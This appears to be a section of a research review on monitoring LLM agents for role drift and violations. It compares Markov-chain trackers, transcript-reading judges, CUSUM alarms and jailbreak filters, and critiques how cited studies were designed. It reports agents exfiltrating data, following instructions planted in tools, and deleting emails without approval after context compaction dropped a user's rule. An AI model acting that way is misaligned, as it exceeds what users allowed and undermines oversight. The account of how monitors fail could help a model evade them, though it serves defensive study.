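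## Does a tracked state detect more than a reading of the transcript?

Even if earlier turns do affect what an agent does next, that doesn't justify tracking a hidden state, because a judge that reads the whole transcript sees the earlier turns too. A tracker computes its state from the same text, usually after discarding most of it. If hₜ is the transcript up to turn t and bₜ is the tracked estimate, then

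bₜ = f(hₜ), so p(drift | hₜ, bₜ) = p(drift | hₜ)

A judge that read the transcript hₜ perfectly would learn nothing more from the tracked state bₜ. A tracker can detect more than a real judge only where the judge reads the transcript imperfectly, or where the tracker has information the judge lacks, such as activations or statistics from many earlier runs.

### Cost, forecasts and content

The plainest argument for a tracker is that it saves time and money. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that a typical Claude Code session reaches more than 100,000 tokens, so re-reading it at every step is slow and expensive. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a judge that re-reads the whole transcript at every step reads about 5 million tokens in total, while a monitor that reads each step once reads 100,000. A judge can narrow this gap by storing earlier results and judging only new text, as *AgentTrust*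 does where it can.

A tracker with a transition model can also forecast, for example, the chance of a violation within five steps. An operator who doubts an alarm can look up the state and transition probabilities that produced it, whereas a judge's written explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

The argument for the judge is that it takes content into account. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts the judge with the user's request, the surrounding context and the full record of the run. The judge assesses whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and, separately, whether it did anything unsafe, even at the user's request. A judge can tell an email full of customer records from one with an anonymised summary, which a tracker can't do if it records only "sent an email". The judge also doesn't need a predefined list of states.

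Real judges make many mistakes when they read transcripts, though. *DriftNet* (2026) cites benchmarks on which even frontier models reach only 76.7% F1 when they classify whole runs as safe or unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe runs caught). A tracker could therefore do much better.

### Tracking an agent's access to data

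*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a tracker for agents whose steps look harmless one by one but add up to a violation. An agent might read a customer file, write a summary and then email it outside the company. This agent has overstepped its role, even if its manner hasn't changed.

The state has three parts. Data exposure records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on five levels from none to credentials. Tool power records the strongest tool it has used, from reading files, through writing files and running code, to network access. Reversibility records whether someone could undo what it has done. The first two never fall, because each records the highest level reached so far.

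These parts combine into 60 states, and 12 rules sort those states into five risk levels. For example, reading internal data and writing a file is "mild", while reading credentials is "elevated" even if the agent does nothing with them. An agent that has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible is classed as "violated".

Claude Sonnet carried out 40 simulated tasks about nine times each, which gave 357 runs and 2,947 steps. The researchers counted the moves between risk levels in 285 of these runs:

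| Level now | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

This is an absorbing Markov chain, because an agent that enters the "violated" state can't leave it. The chance that an agent now at level i commits a violation within h steps is the entry in row i and the "violated" column of Pʰ, where P is the transition matrix. The risk within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, from "critical" and 46% from "mild", although "mild" ought to be the safer level.

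Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the mild states came disproportionately from tasks that nearly always ended in a violation, so they fitted a separate matrix to each of four task categories. In communication tasks, such as writing to clients, the five-step risk of a violation was 85% from "mild" and 97% from "elevated". In data handling, it was between 56% and 67% from every level. In system administration and code debugging, it was below 5% from every level. The monitor looks up this risk after each step and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

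The researchers also conclude that every agent will commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. The design of the chain guarantees this, because "violated" is the only state without an exit and every other state can lead to it. An agent at "critical" avoids a violation for n steps with probability 0.93ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The chain has no state for finishing the task safely, although 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. If an agent at "critical" also had a 14% chance of finishing at each step, its eventual risk would be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.14), or one third. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, so they base the monitor on the five-step risk.

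They tested it on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge that also sees the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov chain | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The chain raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. It took less than 0.01 milliseconds per step, while the judges took roughly 600 milliseconds.

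No judge in this comparison read the full transcript, so the result can't show that tracking detects more than reading the transcript does. The tasks also differed, since the judges had to say whether the present action was a violation, while the chain predicted whether a violation would follow.

### What the task category predicts by itself

The paper's own breakdown by category casts doubt on whether tracking explains the result at all:

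| Category | Runs | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what the agent does, catches 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flags 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

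The match is probably exact on the test runs. The researchers set aside a fifth of the runs, balanced by category and outcome, which should have put 20 communication violations, 16 data-handling violations and 4 safe data-handling runs in the test set. The category rule would catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flag 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%).

Given the fitted probabilities, any single threshold between 5% and 56% flags every data-handling run and no technical run, whatever level the agent has reached. The paper finds the best trade-off at thresholds of 40% to 50%.

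None of the paper's further tests includes a category-only baseline. In one, Dhodapkar and Pishori made the chain depend on the previous risk level as well as the present one. Detection and false positives did not change, as they would not if the category alone determined the results. Another test removed parts of the state but measured how well the model predicted the next state, not how well it detected violations. Removing data exposure from the state improved those predictions by 7 points.

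The basic chain predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time. Always guessing "no change" should do about as well, because the most likely next level in the pooled matrix is always the current one.

Tracking could still help with timing. A category rule flags a run before the agent has done anything, while a tracker can let the agent work until it touches sensitive data. But a useful monitor must also distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones within a category. None of the communication runs were safe, so they can't test this. Judging from the totals, the monitor appears to have flagged all four safe data-handling runs.

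The labels also give the tracker an advantage, because they come from the same rules as its states. An agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email counts as violating even if it removed everything sensitive first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier can't check the body of an email and that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. A judge that correctly approved a clean email would be marked wrong, so 52.6% may understate even a one-step judge's ability.

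### Learning a separate chain for each task

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, start from yes-or-no facts that an expert chooses. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. With nᵢⱼ observed moves from state i to state j, nᵢ moves out of i in total and kᵢ permitted destinations, the estimated transition probability is

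p(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Adding 1 gives a nonzero probability to permitted moves that never appeared in the data. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The main test used GPT-4o-mini in a simulated household, with 30 runs per task to learn each chain. The last two columns below compare each setting with no monitor:

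| Response and threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

At the strictest setting, stopping runs prevented 94% of unsafe runs and 82% of completions. This is only a little better than stopping runs at random, which would prevent both in equal proportion.

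Warnings worked much better, presumably because a warned agent can correct itself and carry on. But each warning names the safety rule at risk, and no agent in the experiment received the same text on a fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that reminders triggered by measured drift work better than scheduled ones, so the wording of the warnings may matter more here than the prediction.

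Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but the threshold that produced it also triggered an alarm on every safe run. At a threshold of θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a collision. The method's formal guarantee of accuracy requires at least 185 runs, and they used 30. They compared the method only with a rule-based monitor and one based on signals such as speed and distance, not with a judge that reads the transcript.

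### Scoring messages with and without memory

Some monitors that claim to detect drift carry no state at all. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes one for coding agents whose activations the user can't read. It compares the embedding of each user message q with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. The score is

score(q) = s⁺(q) − s⁻(q)

where s⁺ is the weighted average cosine similarity to the three closest good descriptions and s⁻ is the same for the bad ones. A low score triggers a warning to the agent.

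Wang's changes to the system raised its AUC on 100 invented messages from 0.51 to 0.92. Most of the gain came from replacing maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" with first-person sentences about specific tasks. The final step, from 0.84 to 0.92, added descriptions based on messages the system had misclassified in the same test. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang writes that the figures will follow.

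The system doesn't process the agent's replies, so it can detect a request that invites a known mistake but not an agent that has already left its role. With its warnings, judged behaviour improved by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 across six models and 20 risky messages, which could easily be chance. One of four measures, resistance to inventing past agreements, improved by 0.07. That improvement was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for testing four measures.

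By contrast, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, fitted a complete state-space model. They wanted to stop users from leading a chatbot, over several turns, to a harmful answer. With uₖ and zₖ as the embeddings of the user's message and the reply at turn k, the model is

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ)

Here f and g are neural networks trained to predict the replies in recorded conversations. A third network uses the previous state and the new message to estimate how likely the reply is to be unsafe. The filter blocks the message unless the probability of the most likely safe rating exceeds that of "unsafe" by more than a chosen margin.

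Hu and colleagues call this a barrier function, a term from control engineering for a quantity that marks a boundary the system must not cross. It is meant to keep the conversation in states from which no plausible message could produce an unsafe reply. Proving that it does would require checking every plausible message. The training instead relies on the assumption that the recorded attacks are the worst possible, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of attack.

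The replies help to train f, but f does not take them as input during a conversation. The filter therefore predicts the state without using them to correct it. If the agent replied out of character, the tracked state would not change, so the method would have to be modified to detect role drift.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared this filter with a model that reads the whole conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write an analysis before every reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, scores an innocent and a harmful reading of the user's intent, and then decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse. They measured how often seven kinds of attack succeeded, and how often each defence fully answered harmless questions on sensitive subjects:

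| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless questions answered fully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Barrier function | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| STAIR, trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Against the barrier function, the rate at which attacks succeeded ranged from 7.5% for two kinds of attack to 87.4% for another. TRACE had an advantage because its training data covered five of the seven kinds. But even on the other two, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average against TRACE, compared with 53.0% against the barrier function.

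Reading the conversation wasn't enough by itself, since the adapted Llama Guard let through slightly more attacks than the barrier function. The comparison also involves more than detection, because TRACE retrains the chatbot, which may make it better at refusing, while the barrier function only filters what the chatbot receives. The harmless questions were single messages, so the last column doesn't measure how often either defence would interrupt a long, innocent conversation.

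### A tracker against a judge of the full record

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compared a tracker directly with a judge that reads the full record. Their tracker estimates how far an agent has departed from its permitted scope, its assigned goal and the evidence available to it. At each step a language model fills in a structured form about the latest action. Fixed formulas turn the form into three scores and combine them into one deviation dₜ. The tracker then keeps a running total

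sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + dₜ

where γ sets how much of the old total carries over. It raises an alarm when dₜ or sₜ gets too high, and for certain patterns in the form. Because everything after the form is arithmetic, an operator can replay the calculation and see which score caused the alarm.

The test set contained 248 runs on computer, finance and hospital-record tasks. In 80 runs the agent kept to its task, and in 81 it left the task at a known step. In the other 87, each step looked reasonable, but the agent relied on weak evidence, left required work undone or carried on after it finished. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the form, F1 on the runs with a known departure exceeded 93% in every domain. At least 95.8% of the good runs passed without an alarm. On the subtler failures, the median F1 across three models and three domains was only 18.2%.

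The tracker detected the known departures better than AgentAuditor, which judges the full record. On the subtler failures, AgentAuditor's F1 was close to zero. But AgentAuditor was designed to find safety risks and was not prompted to check whether the agent was still doing the assigned task. He et al. also used each monitor's default settings instead of matching the monitors' false positive rates. They built the departures around the same three dimensions that their tracker scores, which gave the tracker a further advantage.

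An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that asking the right questions may matter more than tracking. On a different set of runs, three models scored completed runs on three questions, covering scope, goal and evidence. Each run's score came from its worst step, with no running total. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, even for a model with 4 billion parameters, while the best of nine single-step measures reached 0.73. A judge that read the full record and answered the same three questions might have matched the tracker in the main test, but the comparison didn't include one.

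The language model that fills in the tracker's form also receives the earlier steps, so part of the tracker's success may come from reading the transcript rather than from tracking a state.

### New tools and new benchmarks

A monitor has to work on tasks that its designers never saw. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested this for several detectors of agents that follow instructions planted in a web page or file. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic runs, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo.

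One detector was a small recurrent network, which carries a state from each tool call to the next. A simpler one counted tool calls and ignored their order. Both also received features such as the lengths of the run and the tools' outputs. A third detector used only word frequencies.

The researchers compared these with AlignmentCheck, a judge with no training on either benchmark. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but not what the tools returned, and decides whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set.

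| Detector | AUC on AgentDrift | AUC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts, no order | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 |
| Judge, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 |

On the benchmark it was trained on, the recurrent network beat the tool counts and the judge. This is some evidence that tracking helps, although part of the gain could come from using a different type of model. On the new benchmark, no trained detector did better than chance, while the judge reached 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

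The word-frequency detector had learned how the synthetic data was made rather than how a hijacked agent behaves. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, because five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its harmless ones.

The recurrent network also performed worse with unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name within AgentDrift, the network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. At the threshold set in training, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Once about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar, the network no longer outperformed the simpler detector.

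Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this. The AUC then fell only to 0.794, and the false positive rate never exceeded 7%. The judge also relied on tool names, and its AUC dropped to 0.765 without them.

The judge's result on AgentDojo may somewhat overstate how well it works, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee usable alarms. If only 2% of runs were hijacked, more than 90% of the Llama judge's alarms on either benchmark would be false.

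The comparison also gave the detectors different inputs. The recurrent network received tool names and a few counts and lengths, while the judge received the user's request and the details of each action. The network's failure is therefore evidence against its inputs and training data, not against tracked states in general. A tracker that used the judge's verdicts as its observations might transfer just as well as the judge.

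### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest way to give the tracked state and the transcript reading the same observations is to use one judge for both. For the tracked state, the judge would score each turn separately, and a hidden-state model would filter the scores. For the transcript reading, the judge would read the full transcript up to the current turn and give a single verdict. In both cases, it would receive the agent's role and the same definition of drift. Comparing the hidden-state model with a running average of the separate scores would show whether the model adds anything beyond simple smoothing.

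Next, the researcher would set each monitor's threshold on a separate group of conversations without drift, so that every monitor had the same false positive rate, say 5%. The rate has to be measured per conversation, because even rare errors on single turns add up over a long conversation.

The sample must also include enough safe conversations to estimate the false positive rate precisely. With 34 safe runs, the 11.8% false positive rate in Dhodapkar and Pishori's test had a 95% interval from 5% to 27%. With 400 safe conversations, a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

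The training data should exclude the test tasks and some of the tools. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task about nine times and split the data by run, not by task, so almost every test task must also have appeared in training. The comparison should also include a rule that uses only the task category.

Finally, the labels shouldn't come from either monitor's rules. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on runs whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run is a false positive. For role drift, a researcher could pair each conversation that drifts with a drift-free one on the same task. Half of the conversations in every category would then contain drift, so a monitor that used only the category would do no better than chance.

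## Running such a monitor on deployed agents

Detecting drift is harder in deployment than in a test because drift may be rare, the conversations are unlabelled, and the agent changes whenever its developer updates the model.

Suppose an operator runs an agent that books hotels for travellers and wants to know when the agent starts talking like hotel staff. The operator first chooses what to measure at each turn. A language model judge can be used to detect a change of manner like this one, while tool calls are better suited to checking a limit such as a spending cap. The operator then has to keep the judge's prompt and model fixed, because changing either can alter how often the judge flags a turn.

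To fit the model, the operator needs past transcripts in which people have marked where the agent left its role. If drift is rare, a random sample will contain almost no examples, so the operator has to add suspicious transcripts. Customer complaints are a better way to find these than the judge's flags, because selecting transcripts by flag would make the judge appear to catch more drift than it does. The operator must still use the random sample to estimate the rate at which agents begin to drift.

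Once the agent is live, the filter updates its estimate after every turn, and an alarm rule determines whether to act. The operator later labels a sample of the new conversations and refits the model. The sample should include conversations that raised no alarm, or the operator will never learn what the monitor misses.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes measures that need no labels. One estimates how much the latest message reduces uncertainty about the next, given the message before it. For the model's messages, the result was distinguishable from chance in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a language model, and the researchers did not test false alarms or delay. The measure also does not depend on the agent's assigned role, so an agent that answered every question attentively but in the wrong role, such as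 a hotel clerk, could score well.

### What each party can observe

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Text, tool calls, hidden reasoning and activations | The operator's intentions beyond the system prompt, and the results of the agent's work |
| Operator using an API | System prompt, messages, tool calls and their results, complaints | Activations, and often the full hidden reasoning |
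| Outside auditor | Records from the other two, and its own test conversations | Live traffic, and proof that the records are complete |

Privacy agreements may stop the developer from keeping conversation text. The operator knows the role best and can hold back a tool call until the monitor has checked it. An auditor usually sees a conversation too late to interrupt it, but can recalculate past alarms if the operator has saved each verdict, the fitted probabilities and the threshold.

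### The cumulative-sum rule

The simplest alarm rule is a threshold on the filter's probability of drift. A common alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log [p(xₜ | drifted) / p(xₜ | in role)])

The sum starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. Because the sum can't fall below 0, a long stretch of good behaviour doesn't delay the detection of later drift.

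For the judge that flags 10% of in-role turns and 60% of drifted turns, a flag adds log(0.60 / 0.10) = 1.79 to the running sum, and an unflagged turn adds log(0.40 / 0.90) = −0.81. The sequence flag, flag, no flag, flag gives running sums of 1.79, 3.58, 2.77 and 4.56. With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at the fourth turn, where the filter in the earlier example gave an 81% probability of drift.

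A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Threshold | Average delay once drift begins | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 turns | 100 turns |
| 4 | 6 turns | 360 turns |

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent and that the agent does not return to its role once it drifts. At higher thresholds, each extra point adds about 1.3 turns of delay and makes the interval between false alarms about 2.7 times as long. A rate of one false alarm in 360 turns would affect about one in eight conversations of 50 turns. In the earlier chain, drift lasts only 10 turns on average, so some episodes would end before the alarm.

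Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the rule to a hidden state that switches between faithful and hallucinated text. In the labelled data, hallucination began at 0.4% of faithful tokens, and 91% of hallucinated tokens led to another. If γ is the average interval between false alarms and D is the average evidence from each observation after the change, the shortest possible delay is approximately

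log γ / D

With γ at 100 tokens and D at 3.5, this gives 1.3 tokens. A recurrent network caught fewer than a third of the onsets and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. It was still much faster than a linear classifier, mostly because it scored each token better. Accumulating evidence contributed only about a quarter of the improvement, so an operator may gain more from better per-token scores than from a better alarm rule.

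The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. For the judge in the worked example, it gives a minimum of 7.8 turns, but CUSUM needs only 6. The 1.3-token figure is therefore a rough guide to what is possible.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports a harder test, in which models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. CUSUM and four other alarm rules gave no reliable early warning when they monitored the consistency, coherence or stability of the answers. In GPT-4o-mini, stability rose as accuracy fell, because the model's repeated answers became more alike. The decline also started at the first turn, so there was no period of normal accuracy to use as a baseline. Drift monitors that treat an agent's first few turns as normal have the same problem.

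### Tests that allow a check after every turn

A monitor that checks for drift at every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. Sequential tests can limit the total risk. One such test compares how well the two states explain the whole series so far:

Mₜ = p(x₁, …, xₜ | drifted) / p(x₁, …, xₜ | in role)

If the agent stays in role and the probabilities are correct, the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the conversation lasts. Setting α to 5% gives a threshold of 20. With the judge from the worked example, a flagged turn multiplies Mₜ by 6 and an unflagged turn multiplies it by 0.44, so two flagged turns, one unflagged turn and another flagged turn give 6, 36, 16 and 96. The test would raise its alarm at the second turn, when Mₜ reaches 36.

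The drawback of this guarantee is that Mₜ never resets. After 20 turns in role, its logarithm would typically be about −11. If the agent then drifted, the test would need about 19 more turns to reach the threshold, compared with 6 for CUSUM. However, CUSUM will raise a false alarm in any conversation that goes on long enough.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to agents, using a verifier's score after each step to predict whether the run would fail. They estimated Mₜ by training a classifier for each step on labelled runs. Because such estimates can be wrong, they set the threshold using the highest Mₜ reached in each successful calibration run.

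The second step works with any score, including a filter's probability or a cumulative sum. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of good runs will trigger an alarm, an operator needs at least 59 good runs that resemble future ones. Across six datasets and three agents, the method detected more failing runs than the alternatives Sadhuka and colleagues tried. On one dataset, stopping the runs it flagged preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

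A simpler rule may do nearly as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold on the latest score. On maths problems, it caught fewer wrong solutions than the sequential test but raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, every method caught fewer than 80% of the failures. The score for these conversations came from Llama Guard, a safety classifier that was given the conversation up to that turn. It could therefore already combine evidence from earlier messages, which may be why the sequential test added so little.

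### When drift is rare

Dhodapkar and Pishori reported a 94.7% detection rate and an 11.8% false positive rate for their tracker. If 100 of 100,000 conversations drifted, a monitor with those rates would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 11,800 others, so only about one alarm in 125 would be real.

A second, costlier check can help because it needs to read only the flagged conversations, about 12% of the total. Suppose that it confirms 90% of real drift. Its value then depends on how many of the first monitor's false alarms it repeats:

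| Check | Drifted conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 95 | 11,788 | 1 in 125 |
| Second check repeats 2% of false alarms | 85 | 236 | 1 in 4 |
| Second check repeats 20% of false alarms | 85 | 2,358 | 1 in 29 |

A second judge built on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a check that uses different evidence, such as the completed booking, should be more useful. *SafeDream* (2026) builds a second check into its alarm rule. It adds up risk scores with CUSUM and runs a further analysis when the sum is high but still below the threshold.

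For half of its alarms to be real without a second check, the monitor would need a false positive rate below 0.1%. Confirming such a rate would take about 3,000 conversations without drift, even if the monitor raised no alarm in any of them, because the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate after n such conversations is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The filter also has to use the real rate of drift. The earlier chain gave an agent in role a 5% chance of drifting at each turn. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations of 20 turns drifts, the chance per turn is about 0.005%. The verdicts "flag, flag, no flag, flag" then give a probability of drift of about 0.5%, not 81%. It would take six flags in a row to pass 50%, and that assumes the judge's errors are independent.

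### What can follow an alarm

The easiest response is to remind the agent of its role. As described earlier, Leins and colleagues found that making reminders specific helped much more than timing them by measured drift. Their 1,200 conversations covered six conditions, four models and two levels of ADHD, with 25 conversations for each combination. The fixed schedule gave three reminders. The triggered version gave a reminder when the ADHD score, which ranges from 0 to 54, moved about 4.3 points from its value after the fourth message.

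The triggered reminders had no advantage even though they were more frequent, with a median of four or five per conversation depending on the type. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger reacts only after the agent has drifted, while a schedule can act before that. A more sensitive trigger might do better, but it would interrupt more often.

Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. With specific corrections, it fell from 26.6 to 18.9, so the agents still became noticeably less like the assigned student. The model that wrote the corrections received the same questionnaire ratings that the researchers used to measure success, which may have helped it correct what the judges would score.

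Each reminder stayed in the agent's context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over stretches without a reminder and changed by less than 1 point over stretches with one. Some of this gap exists because scores fell quickly early on, before any reminder. Still, an operator should not expect one correction after an alarm to last for the rest of a conversation.

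In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied chatbots that confirm a user's unsupported beliefs. Each of nine simulated users had a 12-turn conversation under each of three policies, 27 in total. Judges scored how far the chatbot confirmed the belief, from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding prompts lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73).

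A single framing prompt did about as well as periodic grounding. The difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18. If this holds in longer conversations, a good initial instruction could replace repeated ones, but 12 turns may be too few for the initial instruction's effect to fade. The sample is also small, and both the users and the judges were language models.

After a reminder, the agent still chooses its next action. For a serious violation, the operator can block a tool call or pass the conversation to a person, and a developer can use activation capping. Blocking is also risky, because inaction can cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle.

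Their alternative comes from control theory. It combines a monitor with a fallback policy that can take over. Let ℓ(sₜ) be the distance from failure at time t, negative once failure has happened. The value of the present situation z is

V(z) = max over policies [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

This is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything possible to avoid it. The guardrail calculates this for each proposed action and allows the action if the result is positive. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses another.

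Suppose a shopping agent must keep at least $1,000 in its user's account, which holds $1,100. The distance from failure is $100, and a $150 purchase would make it −$50. The guardrail could fall back on buying a cheaper item instead of ending the session. Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback together with reinforcement learning. In simulated driving, shopping and driver assistance, their monitors were more reliable than monitors trained on labeled text.

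This approach suits parts of a role with a measurable limit, such as a budget. It is harder to apply to a booking agent that starts to sound like a hotel clerk, because there is no obvious measure of how close that agent is to failure.

### When the summary drops the rules

Context compaction, the replacement of older messages with a summary, can change an agent's behaviour between one turn and the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction, when the user asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

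In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In wider tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such constraints. A separate program that extracted the constraints and added them back preserved more than 90%.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Seven models never broke a rule while it was fully visible, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when working from its own summary and in 53% when working from one by DeepSeek, so its better record came largely from writing better summaries.

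Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but had no effect when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact. An operator can therefore protect an agent's rules by keeping them in the system prompt. For rules that arrive later, Chen copied the text back after each summary, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations in the main test.

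An agent can still succeed at its task after compaction has dropped some of its instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that two models with long context windows scored about the same no matter how early the software compacted their work. But on a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and about two were missing after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

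Ding and colleagues saw almost no change in Assistant-like answers after compaction. Compaction may therefore weaken an agent's limits more than it changes its manner, and a monitor that checks only personality could miss that weakening.

A hidden-state model can include compaction as an input that raises the chance that the agent leaves its role at the next turn. The judge needs its own copy of the role and any later rules. If it reads only the agent's compacted context, it may approve a violation because compaction removed the rule. The monitor stores the tracked state separately, so the evidence of earlier slips is kept after compaction.

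### Updates, new tools and access to the monitor

A model update can change both how often the agent drifts and how the judge rates its messages. Suppose the new version's writing style makes the judge in the worked example flag 20% of in-role turns instead of 10%. With the monitor's old weights and a threshold of 4, false alarms would occur about every 55 turns instead of every 360, even if the agent kept to its role as well as before. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests suspending old calibration guarantees after such a change and rebuilding them.

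Pooling conversations makes a change like this easier to detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* calculates the smallest fall in accuracy that can be detected 80% of the time in a 20-turn window, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points for one conversation and 5 points for 18 conversations pooled together. An operator could similarly pool the judge's flags across conversations and monitor the overall rate. This rate would show that something had changed after an update, but not which conversations had drifted.

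It is better to test the update before release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 Thinking traffic, had the new model replace the last reply in each with its own, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI warns that the results describe one moment, because user traffic and its own processing change over time. The method is also limited for measuring drift, because the older model wrote the earlier replies. To learn how often the new model leaves its role by itself, an operator also needs full conversations with it.

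New tools can cause similar errors, as they did for the recurrent network Abbasi and colleagues tested. An operator can run the agent with a new tool on ordinary tasks and recalibrate the monitor before trusting its alarms.

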